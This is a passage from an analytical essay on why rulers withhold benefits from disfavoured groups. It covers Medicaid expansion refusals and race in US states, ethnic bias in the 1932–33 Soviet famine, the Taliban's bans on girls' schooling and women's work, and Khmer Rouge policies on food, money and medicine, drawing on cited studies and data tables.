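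Officials in states that refused to expand Medicaid said that even a tenth of the bill was a lot for a state that must balance its budget, that more people might enrol than planners expected, and that Congress might later cut the federal share. They also objected on constitutional grounds. Twenty-six states had sued over the Affordable Care Act, arguing that the federal government could not force them to expand Medicaid by threatening to withhold the federal Medicaid money they already received, and in 2012 the Supreme Court agreed. But the ruling left the choice to each state, so a state could defend its right to refuse the expansion and still accept it.

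It was reasonable to fear a federal cut, but states could guard against one without refusing to expand Medicaid. KFF's *Status of State Action on the Medicaid Expansion Decision* (2026) shows that 13 of the states that expanded have trigger laws, which end the expansion or reopen the decision if the federal share falls. In seven states, voters adopted expansion by ballot after their politicians had refused it, so the refusals did not always reflect what the public wanted.

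In *The Racial Divide in State Medicaid Expansions*, Grogan and Park (2017) tested whether states' decisions on expansion reflected the opinions of different racial groups equally. In national polls, 82% of Black people, 65% of Latinos and 46% of white people supported expansion. Grogan and Park pooled four polls with 4,516 respondents, used state demographics to estimate opinion in each state, and compared the estimates with the states' decisions as of October 2013. States were more likely to expand where white support was higher, but support among other residents made no difference. Where white support was relatively low, states with larger Black populations were significantly less likely to expand.

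Fifty states make a small sample, and the estimates of opinion come from a statistical model. Party also matters, since Republicans have controlled the legislature since 2013 in every state that still refuses. One of those states, Wyoming, has hardly any Black residents. Still, other research is consistent with Grogan and Park's. *States' racial resentment correlates with administrative distancing* reports a correlation of −0.54 between a state's level of racial resentment and its willingness to run its own insurance marketplace under the same law. Racial resentment is a survey measure of, among other things, the belief that Black people should simply try harder. Conservatives tend to score higher on it, so critics have long argued that it partly measures a general dislike of government help.

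A brief on the same research, Scholars Strategy Network's *Expanding Medicaid Is Cost-Effective and Popular, So Why* (2014), blamed partisan and ideological opposition along with race, and predicted that resistance would soften even in the Deep South as "fiscal realities hit home". Louisiana did expand in 2016, but ten states had not by May 2026: Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Kansas, Mississippi, South Carolina, Tennessee, Texas, Wisconsin and Wyoming. KFF's *What the Recent Elections and an Evolving Federal Policy Landscape Could Mean* (2026) still counted ten after the November elections. According to Becker's *1.2 million adults in states without expanded Medicaid fall into coverage gap*, 14.5% of people in these states are uninsured, against 8% elsewhere. Expansion would make 2.4 million uninsured people eligible. Georgia and Wisconsin already cover adults up to the poverty line, but Georgia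 requires them to work or have an exemption.

Whitehead (2026), in *These Governors-Elect Campaigned on Expanding Medicaid. It Won't Be Easy*, reports that voters in Georgia, Kansas, Texas and Wisconsin have just elected governors who campaigned for expansion, which could cover more than a million people in those four states. Only in Wisconsin will the governor's party also control both chambers of the legislature. Bettelheim (2026), in *Medicaid expansion isn't a "slam dunk" for new Dem governors*, adds that the fiscal objections have become stronger. The federal government still pays 90% of the cost of expansion, but a temporary bonus for states that newly expand expired at the start of 2026, and Congress has restricted the taxes on hospitals and other providers that states use to fund their share. Some Texas lawmakers want a bill that would start expansion only if Congress reverses some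 of these changes. Because even supporters now hesitate over the budget, a state's refusal to expand in 2026 is weaker evidence of hostility than a refusal in 2013 was.

### Ukrainians in the Soviet famine

Soviet officials withheld food during the famine of 1932–33, which killed about seven million people, and historians have argued for decades about whether hostility to Ukrainians was part of the reason. In *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024) estimate that roughly 40% of the deaths were in Ukraine, where the death rate was four to six times Russia's. Robert Conquest and Anne Applebaum consider the famine there a deliberate assault. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft attribute the high mortality to bad weather in a region from which the state took a great deal of grain, and see no bias against Ukrainians as such. Stephen Kotkin finds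 no direct evidence that Stalin meant to starve Ukrainians, and Viktor Kondrashin stresses that parts of Russia suffered just as badly.

Researchers had been unable to settle the argument with numbers because there are no figures for deaths by ethnicity and the government had falsified its harvest statistics. Markevich and his co-authors, who are economists, estimated the harvests in two ways, from formerly secret records of how much of the crop the state took and from weather and geography, which officials could not falsify so easily. They then compared provinces of Ukraine, Russia and Belarus in the years between the wars, adjusting for each province's usual death rate and how urban it was.

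Harvests do not explain the deaths, because provinces that grew less grain did not lose more people. Among provinces with the same harvest per person, those with more ethnic Ukrainians had higher mortality in 1933. Ukraine had grown enough in 1932 to feed itself, and the other republics had grown enough to feed the rest of the population. The economists calculate that if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other people, famine deaths would have been 92% lower in Ukraine and 77% lower across the three republics.

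A policy aimed at Ukraine as a territory, or at grain regions in general, could produce part of this pattern, so much of the evidence for ethnic bias comes from comparisons outside Ukraine. About a quarter of the ethnic Ukrainians in the sample lived in Russia and Belarus, and there too mortality rose with their share of the population. Other minorities died at about the same rate as Russians. Mortality dropped sharply across the border from Ukraine into Russia, but the drop disappears after accounting for how many Ukrainians lived in each district. Among provinces with the same harvest, the state also took more grain from those with more Ukrainians, which accounts for about half of the excess deaths. The procurement targets published in 1928, before forced collectivization and the peasant resistance it provoked, had the same bias.

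The 92% figure assumes that nothing else about heavily Ukrainian places made them more vulnerable in 1933, and no set of controls can guarantee that. For lack of reliable mortality data, the study also leaves out Kazakhstan, where 1 to 1.5 million people died, most of them ethnic Kazakhs. In earlier work summarized in Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine*, Naumenko found that weather does not predict the fall in Ukraine's harvest and that districts that were more collectivized had more deaths. The two findings are compatible, since collectivization could have shrunk the harvest while biased quotas helped determine who starved.

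Unequal quotas show that officials treated Ukrainians worse, but not why. Markevich and colleagues cautiously suggest that the Bolsheviks repressed Ukrainians to control farming, because Ukrainians were the largest group on the best land and resisted hardest. According to Nikita Khrushchev's memoirs, Lazar Kaganovich, one of Stalin's closest deputies, liked to say that every Ukrainian was a potential nationalist. This is suspicion of a political rival, which, unlike dislike of Ukrainians as a people, would probably have faded once the government had no revolt to fear.

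### Dislike, desert and rank

People who dislike a group resent anything that benefits its members, however those members behave. People who think the group is lazy object only to helping members who have not earned it, so they should drop their objection when a member clearly works. People who fear losing status care about the gap between their group and the other. They can tolerate help that leaves the other group well below them, but they object to help that would make even its most deserving members their equals.

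A belief that Black people are lazy explains Gilens's results better than general dislike of them does, because white Americans who opposed welfare often supported schools and health care that Black people also used. *The New Racism* (1991), by Paul Sniderman and colleagues, tested this by describing a laid-off worker to respondents and randomly varying the worker's race and reliability. Conservatives did not offer a Black worker less government help than an otherwise identical white one. But people may accept the stereotype of laziness so readily because they already dislike the group, and an experiment that supplies the facts about one worker cannot rule that out. The stereotype is also often wrong. Six in ten adults in the Medicaid coverage gap, who earn too much for Medicaid but too little for subsidized private insurance, live in a family with a worker.

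The best evidence that people oppose benefits to protect their group's rank comes from experiments that threaten that rank. In *Privilege on the Precipice* (2018), Rachel Wetts and Robb Willer told some white Americans that their group's economic advantage was shrinking. These participants became more opposed to welfare programmes that seemed to benefit minorities, but not to programmes that seemed to benefit whites. Grogan and Park's finding about the size of the Black population is harder to interpret. A larger Black population might make white voters fear for their position, but it would also put off voters who disliked Black people or thought them undeserving, because more of the money would go to Black people.

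Jackson's officials objected to Black and white people sharing the water, which Justice White took as an official statement that Black people were "unfit to associate with whites". Neither general dislike nor a belief about laziness fits the city's conduct, since it let Black residents into the zoo and onto the golf courses, and nobody had to earn a ten-cent swim. In a very rich society, satisfying an objection to mixing would cost little, because a controller could give everybody a pool and keep the groups apart. The excluded group would have its material comforts but would still be permanently insulted.

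Fear of losing rank would probably trouble a trillionaire less than it would trouble people near the bottom. In *Last-Place Aversion* (2014), Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues gave players different sums of money and let each one give two dollars to the player just above or just below. Those second from last were the least willing to help the person below, who would then have overtaken them. A trillionaire could give a stranger $50,000 a year without endangering his fortune. But if he depends on the loyalty of guards, officials or voters who are only a little better off than the people he might help, he may withhold the money to please them.

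## The Taliban's bans on girls' education and women's work

Afghanistan's ruler, Hibatullah Akhundzada, also depends on officials and armed men, but he has kept girls out of secondary school even though many of his senior officials wanted them back. He is the supreme leader, or emir, of the Taliban, a movement of clerics and fighters that ruled most of the country from 1996 to 2001 and regained power in August 2021. Foreign governments offered to pay much of the cost of the schools, so Akhundzada's refusal comes close to the case in which a controller withholds a benefit that would cost him nothing.

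### From secondary schools to midwifery

On 17 September 2021, the education ministry told male teachers and boys to return to secondary school and did not mention girls. Local officials enforced the order unevenly, and in December the foreign minister said government secondary schools for girls were open in ten of the 34 provinces. The ministry promised to open the rest when the school year began on 23 March 2022. *The Ban on Older Girls' Education* (2022), by the researcher Ashley Jackson, describes girls arriving that morning with new uniforms and books. One sixteen-year-old in Kabul had been in a geography lesson for almost half an hour when a teacher came in and said the school had to close.

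In December 2022, the government barred women from universities, where more than 100,000 were enrolled, according to Times Higher Education's *Skills shortages mount, five years since Taliban return*. Days later it ordered non-governmental organisations to stop employing Afghan women, and in April 2023 it extended the order to the United Nations. Officials made exceptions for health care and primary schooling. In December 2024 they told medical institutes to stop teaching women, which ended the nursing and midwifery courses that had continued after the university ban. Since September 2025, security forces have kept the UN's Afghan women employees out of its offices. In June 2026, Gagnon told the Security Council that the exclusion continued (*Briefing to the United Nations Security Council*, 2026).

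By November 2026, girls who had finished primary school could still attend Islamic religious classes and language courses, according to ABC News' *Some Afghan women quietly defy Taliban bans* (2026). Women could get some business licences, but the authorities barred them from most jobs and from parks, gyms and beauty salons. Younger girls could still go to school. Girls' gross enrolment in primary school, which compares pupils of any age with the number of children of primary age, rose from 74% in 2022 to 87% in 2024. Because it includes older pupils, this measure overstates how many primary-age girls are in school. Rahmati's *Over Half of Afghan Primary School-Age Children Out of School* (2026) puts the share of primary-age children out of school above 53%.

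### What the counts of excluded girls measure

UN bodies published several totals for excluded girls in 2026. UNICEF's April brief, *The Costs of Inaction on Girls' Education and Women's Labour Force Participation*, gives the two largest, along with a smaller estimate of the effect of the ban alone. UNESCO gave the next largest in August, when it announced that 2.4 million girls "remain excluded", as IANS (2026) reported.

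| Number of girls | Source | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 million | UNICEF, Gagnon | All girls aged 7–18 not attending school in 2024, for any reason |
| 2.6 million | UNICEF, Gagnon | Those among them aged 13–18 |
| 2.4 million | UNESCO | Girls excluded from secondary education as of 2026 |
| 1 million | UNICEF | Girls who reached the end of primary school under the ban and would probably have gone on |

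UNICEF's lowest estimate is that the ban keeps about a million girls out of secondary school over four years. It is based on the roughly 275,000 girls enrolled in the last year of primary school. In 2019, about 90% of such girls went on to secondary school, so the ban stops about 250,000 a year. The estimate excludes girls who were already in secondary school when the Taliban took power. There were nearly a million of them, according to Associated Press' *2.4 million Afghan girls still barred from school, 5 years on* (2026), so including them would nearly double the total.

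The 2.6 million, however, include many girls who would have been out of school anyway. Jackson cites a 2017 Human Rights Watch report that 66% of girls aged 12 to 15 were out of school under the previous government, and that about half the country's districts had no upper secondary school open to girls. UNICEF's *2.6 million girls in Afghanistan denied secondary education since 2021* (2026) attributed the whole number to the Taliban, including absences that poverty, distance and family custom had already caused. But the ban applies to all these girls, so a girl who left school in 2019 cannot now go back.

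UNESCO seems to have changed how it counts the girls denied secondary education. In August 2024, UNESCO (2024) counted at least 1.4 million. By January 2026, a joint statement from UNESCO and UNICEF (2026) gave 2.2 million, an increase of 800,000 in under a year and a half, though only about 250,000 girls finish primary school each year. The forecasts differ for a similar reason. *UNESCO: 2.4mn girls barred from school in Afghanistan* (Joseph, 2026) reports that UNICEF expects the ban to have affected two million girls by 2030, while UNESCO expects nearly four million.

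### The chief justice's argument

The fullest statement of the doctrine is a 302-page book in Arabic by Abdul Hakim Haqqani, the Taliban's chief justice. He wrote it in exile in Pakistan before 2021 and published it in 2022 with a foreword by Hibatullah. *A Taleban Theory of State* (Butt 2023) translates and discusses long passages of it. John Butt is a British journalist who converted to Islam in 1970 and graduated from India's Deoband seminary, whose tradition also shaped the school where Haqqani trained.

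Haqqani begins by arguing that a good state exists to guide people to God's law, unlike states that exist to accumulate wealth. In his view, the Taliban's struggle continued after American troops left because its aim was to establish God's order over the people of Afghanistan. A reader who accepts this would probably not be swayed much by evidence that a policy lowers national income.

Second, Haqqani argues that religious study leads to God, while "contemporary" subjects bring only passing, worldly benefits. He accepts that a state may teach these subjects within a religious framework, but he believes that immersion in them is "lethal, both for people's beliefs and for their actions". He blames them for the atheism that, in his view, once overwhelmed Afghanistan's government.

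Haqqani turns to women only after this. He considers it praiseworthy and necessary for women to learn and teach, and he holds that a woman who has a duty to do something also has a duty to learn about it. He quotes Ibn al-Hajj, a fourteenth-century jurist, who held that a wife whose husband neglects her education may leave home to study without his permission. But Haqqani sees a difficulty in women travelling to study, because he follows the medieval commentator al-Qurtubi in holding that they should stay at home except in urgent need.

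The case for the ban depends on whether algebra or biology is an urgent need, and Butt points out that Haqqani never asks this. Haqqani devotes the rest of the chapter to how women should dress and behave if they have to go out to study. His premises therefore make girls' secular schooling seem unimportant and risky, but he gives no argument in the book that the state must forbid it.

The Taliban's practice suggests that distrust of certain school subjects matters more than concern about girls' travel. Butt has seen large religious schools for girls in Khost, Kandahar and Kunduz, and in Kandahar dozens of minibuses carry pupils to one of them. Girls could travel the same way to study chemistry. In the terms used for other controllers, the regime is conditioning education for a paternalistic reason, since it offers older girls the education it thinks is good for them. Haqqani does not present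 girls as enemies who deserve to suffer, and the rise in primary enrolment makes it unlikely that the regime wants to keep them illiterate.

### Objections from Muslims

Butt disputes the division between religious and contemporary knowledge, because the Quran repeatedly offers the order of nature as evidence of God. In 1869 a committee at Deoband itself shortened the course from ten years to six, partly so that graduates would have time to learn modern sciences. He thinks the hostility to contemporary knowledge is particular to Afghanistan. King Amanullah promoted modern schooling in the 1920s as part of a campaign to secularize society, and many clerics later associated such schooling with communism. Butt argues that Islamic law fixes people's duties to God and to one another but leaves matters such as schooling to change with the times.

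In December 2022, the head of al-Azhar in Cairo, Ahmed al-Tayeb, said that barring women from university contradicted Islamic law. Al-Azhar is the best-known center of Sunni learning. Qatar and Turkey had criticized the closure of girls' secondary schools that spring. The Taliban reply that this is a domestic matter.

The most damaging objection came from Sher Mohammad Abbas Stanikzai, then deputy foreign minister. In January 2025 he told an audience at a religious school that the leadership was doing an injustice to 20 million of the country's 40 million people, and that the restrictions came from the leaders' preference or temperament and had no basis in Sharia. He left Afghanistan soon afterwards, amid reports that Hibatullah had ordered his arrest. Yet Haqqani had assured citizens of free speech in his book, where he quoted the saying that the greatest jihad is to stand up for justice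 before an oppressive ruler.

Stanikzai's charge is hard to test, since a leader can sincerely hold a doctrine that other scholars of the same school consider mistaken. Whether he is sincere makes little difference to a girl who wants to study, but it could matter to anyone trying to change the policy. A better religious argument might persuade a leader who was following the texts, but not one who was using them as an excuse.

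### What the bans cost

UNICEF estimates that restrictions on women's schooling and work cost Afghanistan at least US$84 million a year, or 0.5% of its output. UNICEF's press release, *Restrictions on girls' education and women's employment in Afghanistan* (2026), describes this money as already lost, but the brief itself describes a distant future in which every working-age woman has no more than primary schooling.

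The calculation uses a household survey from 2020, when working women earned an average of 6,708 afghanis a month and those with more education earned more. UNICEF replaces the wages of women with secondary or higher education with the primary-school wage, which lowers the average to 6,368. It assumes that 16.5% of women work in either case and that men take over half of the lost work, and it spreads the loss over 10 million women.

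UNICEF's published figures contain a calculation error. Average monthly earnings per woman, counting those who do not work as earning nothing, are 1,107 afghanis in the first case. In the second, they should be 1,051 (16.5% of 6,368), but UNICEF gives 1,019, which matches a rate of 16%. Correcting this cuts the loss per woman from 88 afghanis a month to 56, and the annual total from $84 million to about $53 million, or 0.3% of output. UNICEF also treats the loss as reducing growth by half a percentage point every year, although its method measures a permanent drop in the level of income, which is a much smaller harm.

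Other choices in the method make the estimate too low. It assumes women's employment stayed at the 2020 rate, so it leaves out women who have lost their jobs because of the bans. Another UNICEF analysis, based on how much extra schooling raises wages, gave a figure of at least $500 million. UNESCO estimates $9.6 billion in lost income by 2066, according to AsiaOne's *Taliban have barred 2.4 million Afghan girls from school since 2021* (2026). It is more certain that the bans make Afghanistan poorer than by how much, because these estimates vary so widely.

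The forecast that Afghanistan will lose 20,000 women teachers and 5,400 health workers by 2030 is better supported. UNICEF projects that women will retire or emigrate with no newly trained women to replace them, and describes the numbers as upper limits. School censuses show that the number of women teaching in basic education fell from 72,963 in 2022 to 66,208 in 2024. If the decline continued at that pace until 2030, the number would fall by about 20,000 more.

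The bans also harm boys' education, much as some white children lost their schooling in Prince Edward County. The government has stopped women from teaching boys, and UNESCO's Hoda Jaberian says this leaves boys with unqualified male teachers or no teacher at all. Boys' attendance fell from 72% in 2019 to 67% in 2024. UNICEF suggests that some schools may have closed because there were too few boys to sustain them, though it has no data to confirm this.

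Most of these losses fall on families rather than on the men who decide. Government revenue is about 15.5% of output, so a loss of $53 million would cost the treasury roughly $8 million a year, which a ruler who cared only about his budget might hardly notice. Foreign money is a better test of Hibatullah's motives, because there was much more of it and he knew about it in advance. In January 2022, an American envoy said that the United States would pay all teachers' salaries if girls' schools reopened. The World Bank had found more than $1 billion in frozen funds for education, health and other services, and donors were to meet on 31 March to consider a UN appeal for $4.4 billion. None of this money would have gone directly to the Taliban, but it would have relieved a government that had budgeted about $105 million for education. For the schools at least, c in the decision rule was probably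 negative, meaning that Hibatullah would have gained materially by reopening them.

Hibatullah closed girls' secondary schools eight days before the donors met. The United States cancelled planned talks, and Russia is still the only country that recognizes his government, as Tabla's *UNESCO Says 2.4 million Afghan Girls Denied Access to Secondary Education* (2026) notes. Some people told Jackson in 2022 that the leadership had failed to foresee the reaction. Ignorance might explain the first few months, but not the later university ban or keeping the schools closed for more than four years. A stronger reason to doubt that he was willing to lose foreign support over the ban is that he lost only part of it. Donors gave $989 million in humanitarian aid in 2025, and UNICEF supported 3.7 million children in public schools that year. Hibatullah may have learned that foreigners would keep paying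 for much of what Afghans needed whether or not he let girls study.

### Who wanted the schools closed in March 2022

Jackson's account of the reversal draws on interviews with 23 people, including six in or close to the Taliban and eleven diplomats or aid officials. Ministers and other leaders met in the southern city of Kandahar for three days from 20 March, and most expected the schools to reopen. Hoping religious conservatives would accept larger measures, the leadership had already given them some token victories, such as banning the old national flag and ending the Nawruz new year holiday.

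By one account, nearly two dozen senior clerics, including Chief Justice Haqqani, then discussed issuing a religious ruling against the schools. In another, Haqqani and a few powerful colleagues spoke against them in the meeting. Few people argued back, although all three of Hibatullah's deputies, including the interior minister, Sirajuddin Haqqani (from a different family), reportedly accepted reopening. Hibatullah sided with the minority. The ministry was still reassuring aid workers on 21 March, and officials later gave conflicting reasons for the decision, such as a shortage of teachers and the wrong uniforms.

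Jackson suspects that religion mattered less than the movement's internal politics. Many conservatives felt excluded from major decisions, and they could show their displeasure by blocking this one. This success seems to have encouraged them, since within a week the government required male employees to grow beards and banned women from flying without a male relative.

A power struggle explains the timing well, but not why clerics chose to fight over this issue. Clerics who did not care whether girls studied could have fought over cabinet posts or money instead. Jackson herself reports that some clerics find it deeply disturbing for girls of marriageable age to walk to school in public, even when covered. The struggle also explains less as time passes. By June 2026, Gagnon saw no meaningful political or armed challenge to Taliban rule, and a secure emir has less need to appease a faction.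 He may still value a ban that only he can lift because it reminds his ministers that he is in charge, and no public evidence rules this out.

Another theory is that reopening the schools would split the fighters or drive some of them to more extreme groups. During the insurgency, the Taliban managed this risk with deliberately vague rules. Commanders generally allowed primary schools for girls, hardly any secondary schools operated in the movement's strongholds, and the leadership avoided taking a position. The patchwork of late 2021 worked in much the same way. Concern for unity would explain why Hibatullah did not force schools on reluctant villages, but not why he closed those that local commanders had already accepted. By 2024, UNICEF recorded no girls in the seventh grade or above.

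If Hibatullah were using the girls to bargain with foreign states, he would probably have stated his terms or accepted an offer. Officials did hint in early 2022 that they expected money for education, and they have left themselves room to trade by calling the bans temporary. But Hibatullah refused the salaries and the prospect of recognition, and for years he has added new bans instead of taking up the offer. Haqqani also insists in his book that the Emirate will never bow to outside pressure. Jackson warned that public criticism from abroad would make girls' schooling look like a foreign demand, which would make it harder for sympathetic officials to concede. Foreign states may therefore have affected the policy mainly through the leaders' pride.

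Rural custom may partly explain the bans, because many families kept older girls at home long before 2021, and Jackson thinks that suspicion of schools is strongest among southern rural clerics like those who prevailed in Kandahar. But the Taliban would not need a national ban if families still followed the custom willingly. Jackson found that many girls' schools had stayed open after September 2021 because parents or teachers pressed for them. Arab News' *Torment of Afghan fathers as daughters deprived of education* (2026) describes fathers across the country, some deeply religious, who question the ban. Custom probably shaped the clerics' beliefs, but they are now imposing it on families who have abandoned it.

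Factional politics best explains the decision on 23 March, while doctrine best explains why the policy lasted and spread. Money would do little to change either, except perhaps by strengthening the pragmatists. Gagnon thinks Afghanistan's future depends largely on the tension between the pragmatists and the ideologues.

### Secret schools and permitted classes

The Taliban's ban extends to private girls' schools, so it is more than a refusal to pay for girls' education. They enforce it unevenly, however. *Beyond the Ban* (2026), by Rachel Reid of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, describes student groups, determined local teachers and larger charities that teach older girls in person or online. One teenager, Sima, attends eleventh-grade classes online six days a week. Nobody knows how many girls study this way, partly because much of the teaching is secret.

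In the first years after the takeover, many clandestine schools met in person. As the authorities gained more control over daily life, some organizers had to close or move online. This fits the rule for blocking, which predicts that a ruler whose objection has not changed will enforce a ban more widely when policing becomes easier. Moving online leaves out the poorest girls. UNICEF USA's *By Restricting Girls' Education, Afghanistan Faces Future With Fewer Teachers, Health Workers* describes Wahida, a fourteen-year-old whose mother cleans a hospital by night and a school by day and cannot afford a phone or an internet connection for her daughter.

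The morality police treat women's work the same way. ABC News describes a 40-year-old beautician in Kabul whose husband could not find a job. She opened a secret salon in a rented flat and had about 30 clients before the authorities raided it and took her equipment and nearly all the furniture. The salon had cost the government nothing, so the raid cannot have been meant to save money. A ministry spokesman told reporters that the priority was to keep "our sisters" completely safe and able to enjoy their rights under Sharia. She has since opened another salon, which employs seven young women.

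Other classes run with official knowledge. UNESCO and its partners have more than 1,000 people teaching literacy and practical skills, often in their own homes. UNICEF supports 3,500 learning centres where girls up to 15 who missed primary school can catch up, and these enrolled 85,000 girls in 2024. UNICEF also funds training for young women in trades such as carpet weaving. The Taliban seem to object specifically to education that would prepare a woman for university and a profession outside the home. If they wanted women to be as badly off as possible, they would close these classes too.

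### The women the regime still needs

UNICEF names teaching, health care and law enforcement as the only sectors in which educated women can still work fairly freely, though even there they cannot manage anyone and must work apart from male colleagues. These exemptions are better evidence of the regime's needs than of its goodwill, because without women, men would have to do these jobs at close quarters with other men's wives and daughters. Many Afghan families will not let a male doctor treat a woman, and a government that insists on separating the sexes needs women to teach girls, deliver babies and search female suspects.

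Butt notes that the Taliban accept women as health workers, and he asks how anyone is to become a nurse, midwife or doctor without a contemporary education. By Haqqani's own rule, women have a duty to learn any work they have a duty to do. Sixteen months after Butt's review appeared, the government nevertheless stopped women from training as nurses and midwives. Female patients now depend on women who qualified earlier, and UNICEF expects Afghanistan to have lost up to 9,600 skilled female health workers by 2035.

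## How the Khmer Rouge denied food, medicine and money

The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 17 April 1975 to January 1979, killed experienced doctors or drove them into hiding, and put teenagers in charge of the sick. The Taliban, by comparison, stopped training midwives but let existing ones keep working. The Khmer Rouge also abolished money, banned private cooking and forbade hungry people to gather wild food. DeFalco's *Justice and Starvation in Cambodia* puts the deaths from the resulting famine at between 500,000 and 1.5 million.

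The Communist Party of Kampuchea, led by Pol Pot, was the core of the movement. It hid its existence until September 1977 and called itself Angkar, "the Organisation". According to the ECCC, the UN-backed tribunal that later tried the surviving leaders, the party wanted to turn Cambodians into an atheist, homogeneous society of worker-peasants. At a secret meeting in May 1975, its Central Committee allowed only five to ten years to modernize farming and fifteen to twenty to build an industrial base, according to Heder and Pheana's *Kampuchea-China Economic Relations as Indicated by Official Democratic Kampuchea Records* (2026). The study, published by the Documentation Center of Cambodia, draws on the regime's secret trade ledgers. The leaders insisted on self-reliance, so rice exports had to pay for machinery. They called the programme the Super Great Leap Forward, echoing Mao Zedong's campaign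 in China.

### Cities, money and cooking pots

Emptying the cities supplied the party with farm workers and broke up the places where traders, officials and the educated lived. In April 1975 soldiers drove at least two million people out of Phnom Penh. Party leaders correctly said the capital was short of food. Five years of civil war and American bombing had cut the national rice crop by 84%, and the city had been relying on American airdrops. But the new government also expelled the foreign organizations that were bringing food aid, and DeFalco concludes that, whatever its other reasons, it evacuated the city as part of its plan for a rural society.

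The party banned money almost at once. People with savings could no longer buy food except by secret barter. One family in DeFalco's account traded the last of its gold for three cans of rice. The state still used money in its own books, and in a list from June 1976 the commerce ministry valued rice at one riel a kilogram. Hou Yuon, a well-known leftist who opposed the abolition of money, disappeared soon after the victory, apparently killed on the party's orders. Hu Nim, the propaganda minister, reportedly suggested bringing money back after a bad harvest, to give peasants a reason to grow more. The party executed him in 1977 at S-21, its main prison for suspected traitors.

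The Khmer Rouge extended its abolition of private property to meals. It ordered communal eating in 1976 and had imposed it nationwide by early 1977. Its officials, known as cadres, confiscated pots and banned vegetable gardens, and a party slogan listed people who secretly boiled rice among the enemies of the revolution. The party also treated fish, fruit and game as the revolution's property, so foraging counted as theft. Sung Phareth, who was eleven in 1975, describes cadres searching the houses in her village every three days and taking her family's only cooking pot. Her two younger sisters, left with a grandmother too weak to watch them, ate earth and died.

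### Medicine

Self-reliance also meant doing without foreign medicine and the doctors of the old society. The regime distrusted educated people, and DeFalco cites an estimate that Cambodians with at least secondary schooling had a nearly 30% chance of dying under it. The "revolutionary hospitals" were often little more than places to leave the sick. Most of the staff were girls of 14 or 15 whom the party had chosen for their political background and who had no more than three months' training. They handed out balls of root, bark and sap that people called "rabbit droppings", and used dirty needles to inject similar mixtures dissolved in coconut juice. State radio presented home-made medicine as an achievement and told listeners that villagers were producing their own vitamins and malaria drugs.

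The country had some real medicine. By early 1976 China had donated 10,000 sets of injection needles and either 240 or 301 tons of medicine, depending on the ledger. Radio broadcasts also called on people to collect and store the modern medicines left in the emptied towns. In the first two weeks of August 1976, the commerce ministry sent almost 37 million capsules to regional authorities and the army's general staff, in quantities set by Pol Pot's office. That was enough for about five capsules for each of roughly seven million Cambodians. Heder and Pheana think that state bodies and soldiers probably received the capsules, and DeFalco knows of no civilian who reported getting any. The ledger does not show what the regional authorities did with their shares, so some capsules may have reached villages.

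A real shortage therefore explains part of the neglect, but not why cadres took medicine from Phareth's grandmother. She had been treating herself from a hidden stock of pre-revolutionary medicine until they found it. They may have wanted it for the party, but the amount was tiny. The party also taught cadres to doubt that people were ill at all. According to one slogan, the sick were "victims of their own imagination".

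### From the rice target to the ration

The party demanded three tons of rice per hectare. Cambodian farmers had averaged between 1.1 and 1.3 tons in the later 1960s, and even in 2006 they averaged only about 2.5. A draft Four-Year Plan from 1976 forecast that the country would harvest 26.7 million tons between 1977 and 1980 and export about seven million at roughly $200 a ton. The party never formally issued the plan, but it had already announced the three-ton goal to members in its magazine that June. Pol Pot told officials that raising the harvest would be easier than defeating the Americans.

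He also had the quotas set in tons, so that everyone could understand them, rather than as a share of the harvest. In an invented example, planners expect 3,000 tons from a cooperative (a village or group of villages farming as one unit) and tell it to deliver 1,000. If it harvests only 1,200, it still owes 1,000, and its members have 200 tons to live on instead of 2,000. This is how unreachable targets caused food shortages even where the harvest was normal.

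To meet the target, people worked ten to fourteen hours a day in the fields or on dams and canals, mostly without machines or trained engineers. By one estimate, 70–80% of the irrigation works were useless by the mid-1980s. Local officials could not say the plan was failing. A district that reported success could fly an honorary red flag, while one that fell short risked a purge in which its leaders might be tortured and shot. DeFalco argues that officials reported harvests that did not exist and made up the difference by taking villagers' food. The central leadership carefully counted the rice each region delivered but had no system for checking what people ate.

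The rice then went to state warehouses around Phnom Penh. Ros Suoy, who worked at two of them, told the tribunal that four or five mills ran constantly to prepare rice for export. His warehouse sent salt and cement back to the provinces, but never rice.

Officially, everyone was entitled to about 0.85 kilograms of rice a day, above the pre-war average of 0.6, and the Four-Year Plan promised a daily dessert by 1979. But survivors from many parts of the country remember two small ladles of watery gruel. How much food people actually received depended on their rank and how useful they were. Phareth was often hungry, but her work unit ate comparatively well because it was building an important dam. Her grandmother and sisters, who could not work, starved. The local cadres had their own chef. At another dam, Trapeang Thma, supervisors threatened to cut the rations of anyone who disobeyed.

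### Rice from China and rice for China

The regime talked of self-reliance but secretly accepted foreign rice. Between 30 April and 31 October 1975, China delivered about 60,500 tons as a gift. At the pre-war rate of consumption, this would have fed the two million people expelled from Phnom Penh for about fifty days. The same aid programme included some 3,000 tons of military supplies and 67,000 tons of fuel and lubricants. The regime did not tell Cambodians about any of this aid on the radio or in the party's internal magazines.

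It is uncertain whether anyone ate the Chinese rice, and if so, who. DeFalco suspects that it was seed, because it is listed in the ledgers as "33 Assistance Rice" and a fast-growing Chinese variety grew to about 33 centimetres. Heder and Pheana think it fed state institutions and the armed forces. The recipients in the port's records include a municipal market and a logistics office, which fits food better than seed. But those records cover only a small part of the gift, and the two studies report very different quantities from them. For what appears to be the same document of March 1976, DeFalco gives 4,970,122 kilograms, while Heder and Pheana give "almost five tons", about a thousandth as much. DeFalco's figure is more plausible for a port that had received 60,000 tons, but it is still only about 8% of that total.

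The regime also seems to have turned down rice from China. Van Rit, a former trade official, said in 2003 that Mao had offered Pol Pot rice and that Pol Pot had asked instead for two million hoes, so that people could grow their own. This was hearsay, and the available record of the two leaders' meeting in June 1975 does not mention aid. But the Chinese shipments did include exactly two million hoes.

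No surviving document gives the total amount of rice that left Cambodia. Individual records mention 5,000 tons for Madagascar and an offer of 50,000 tons to North Korea, and in January 1977 the radio announced that the government was preparing 150,000 tons for export. Heder and Pheana reproduce Chinese statistics on the value of trade in all goods, which can be used to calculate a rough ceiling on rice sales to China. The last two columns below assume that Cambodia exported only rice, at the Four-Year Plan's price of $200 a ton, and that a person eats 219 kilograms of rice a year.

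| Year | China's exports to Cambodia | Cambodia's exports to China | Equivalent in rice | People it would feed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $25.5 million | $6.5 million | 32,000 tons | 148,000 |
| 1976 | $31.9 million | $4.2 million | 21,000 tons | 95,000 |
| 1977 | $67.5 million | $12.3 million | 62,000 tons | 282,000 |
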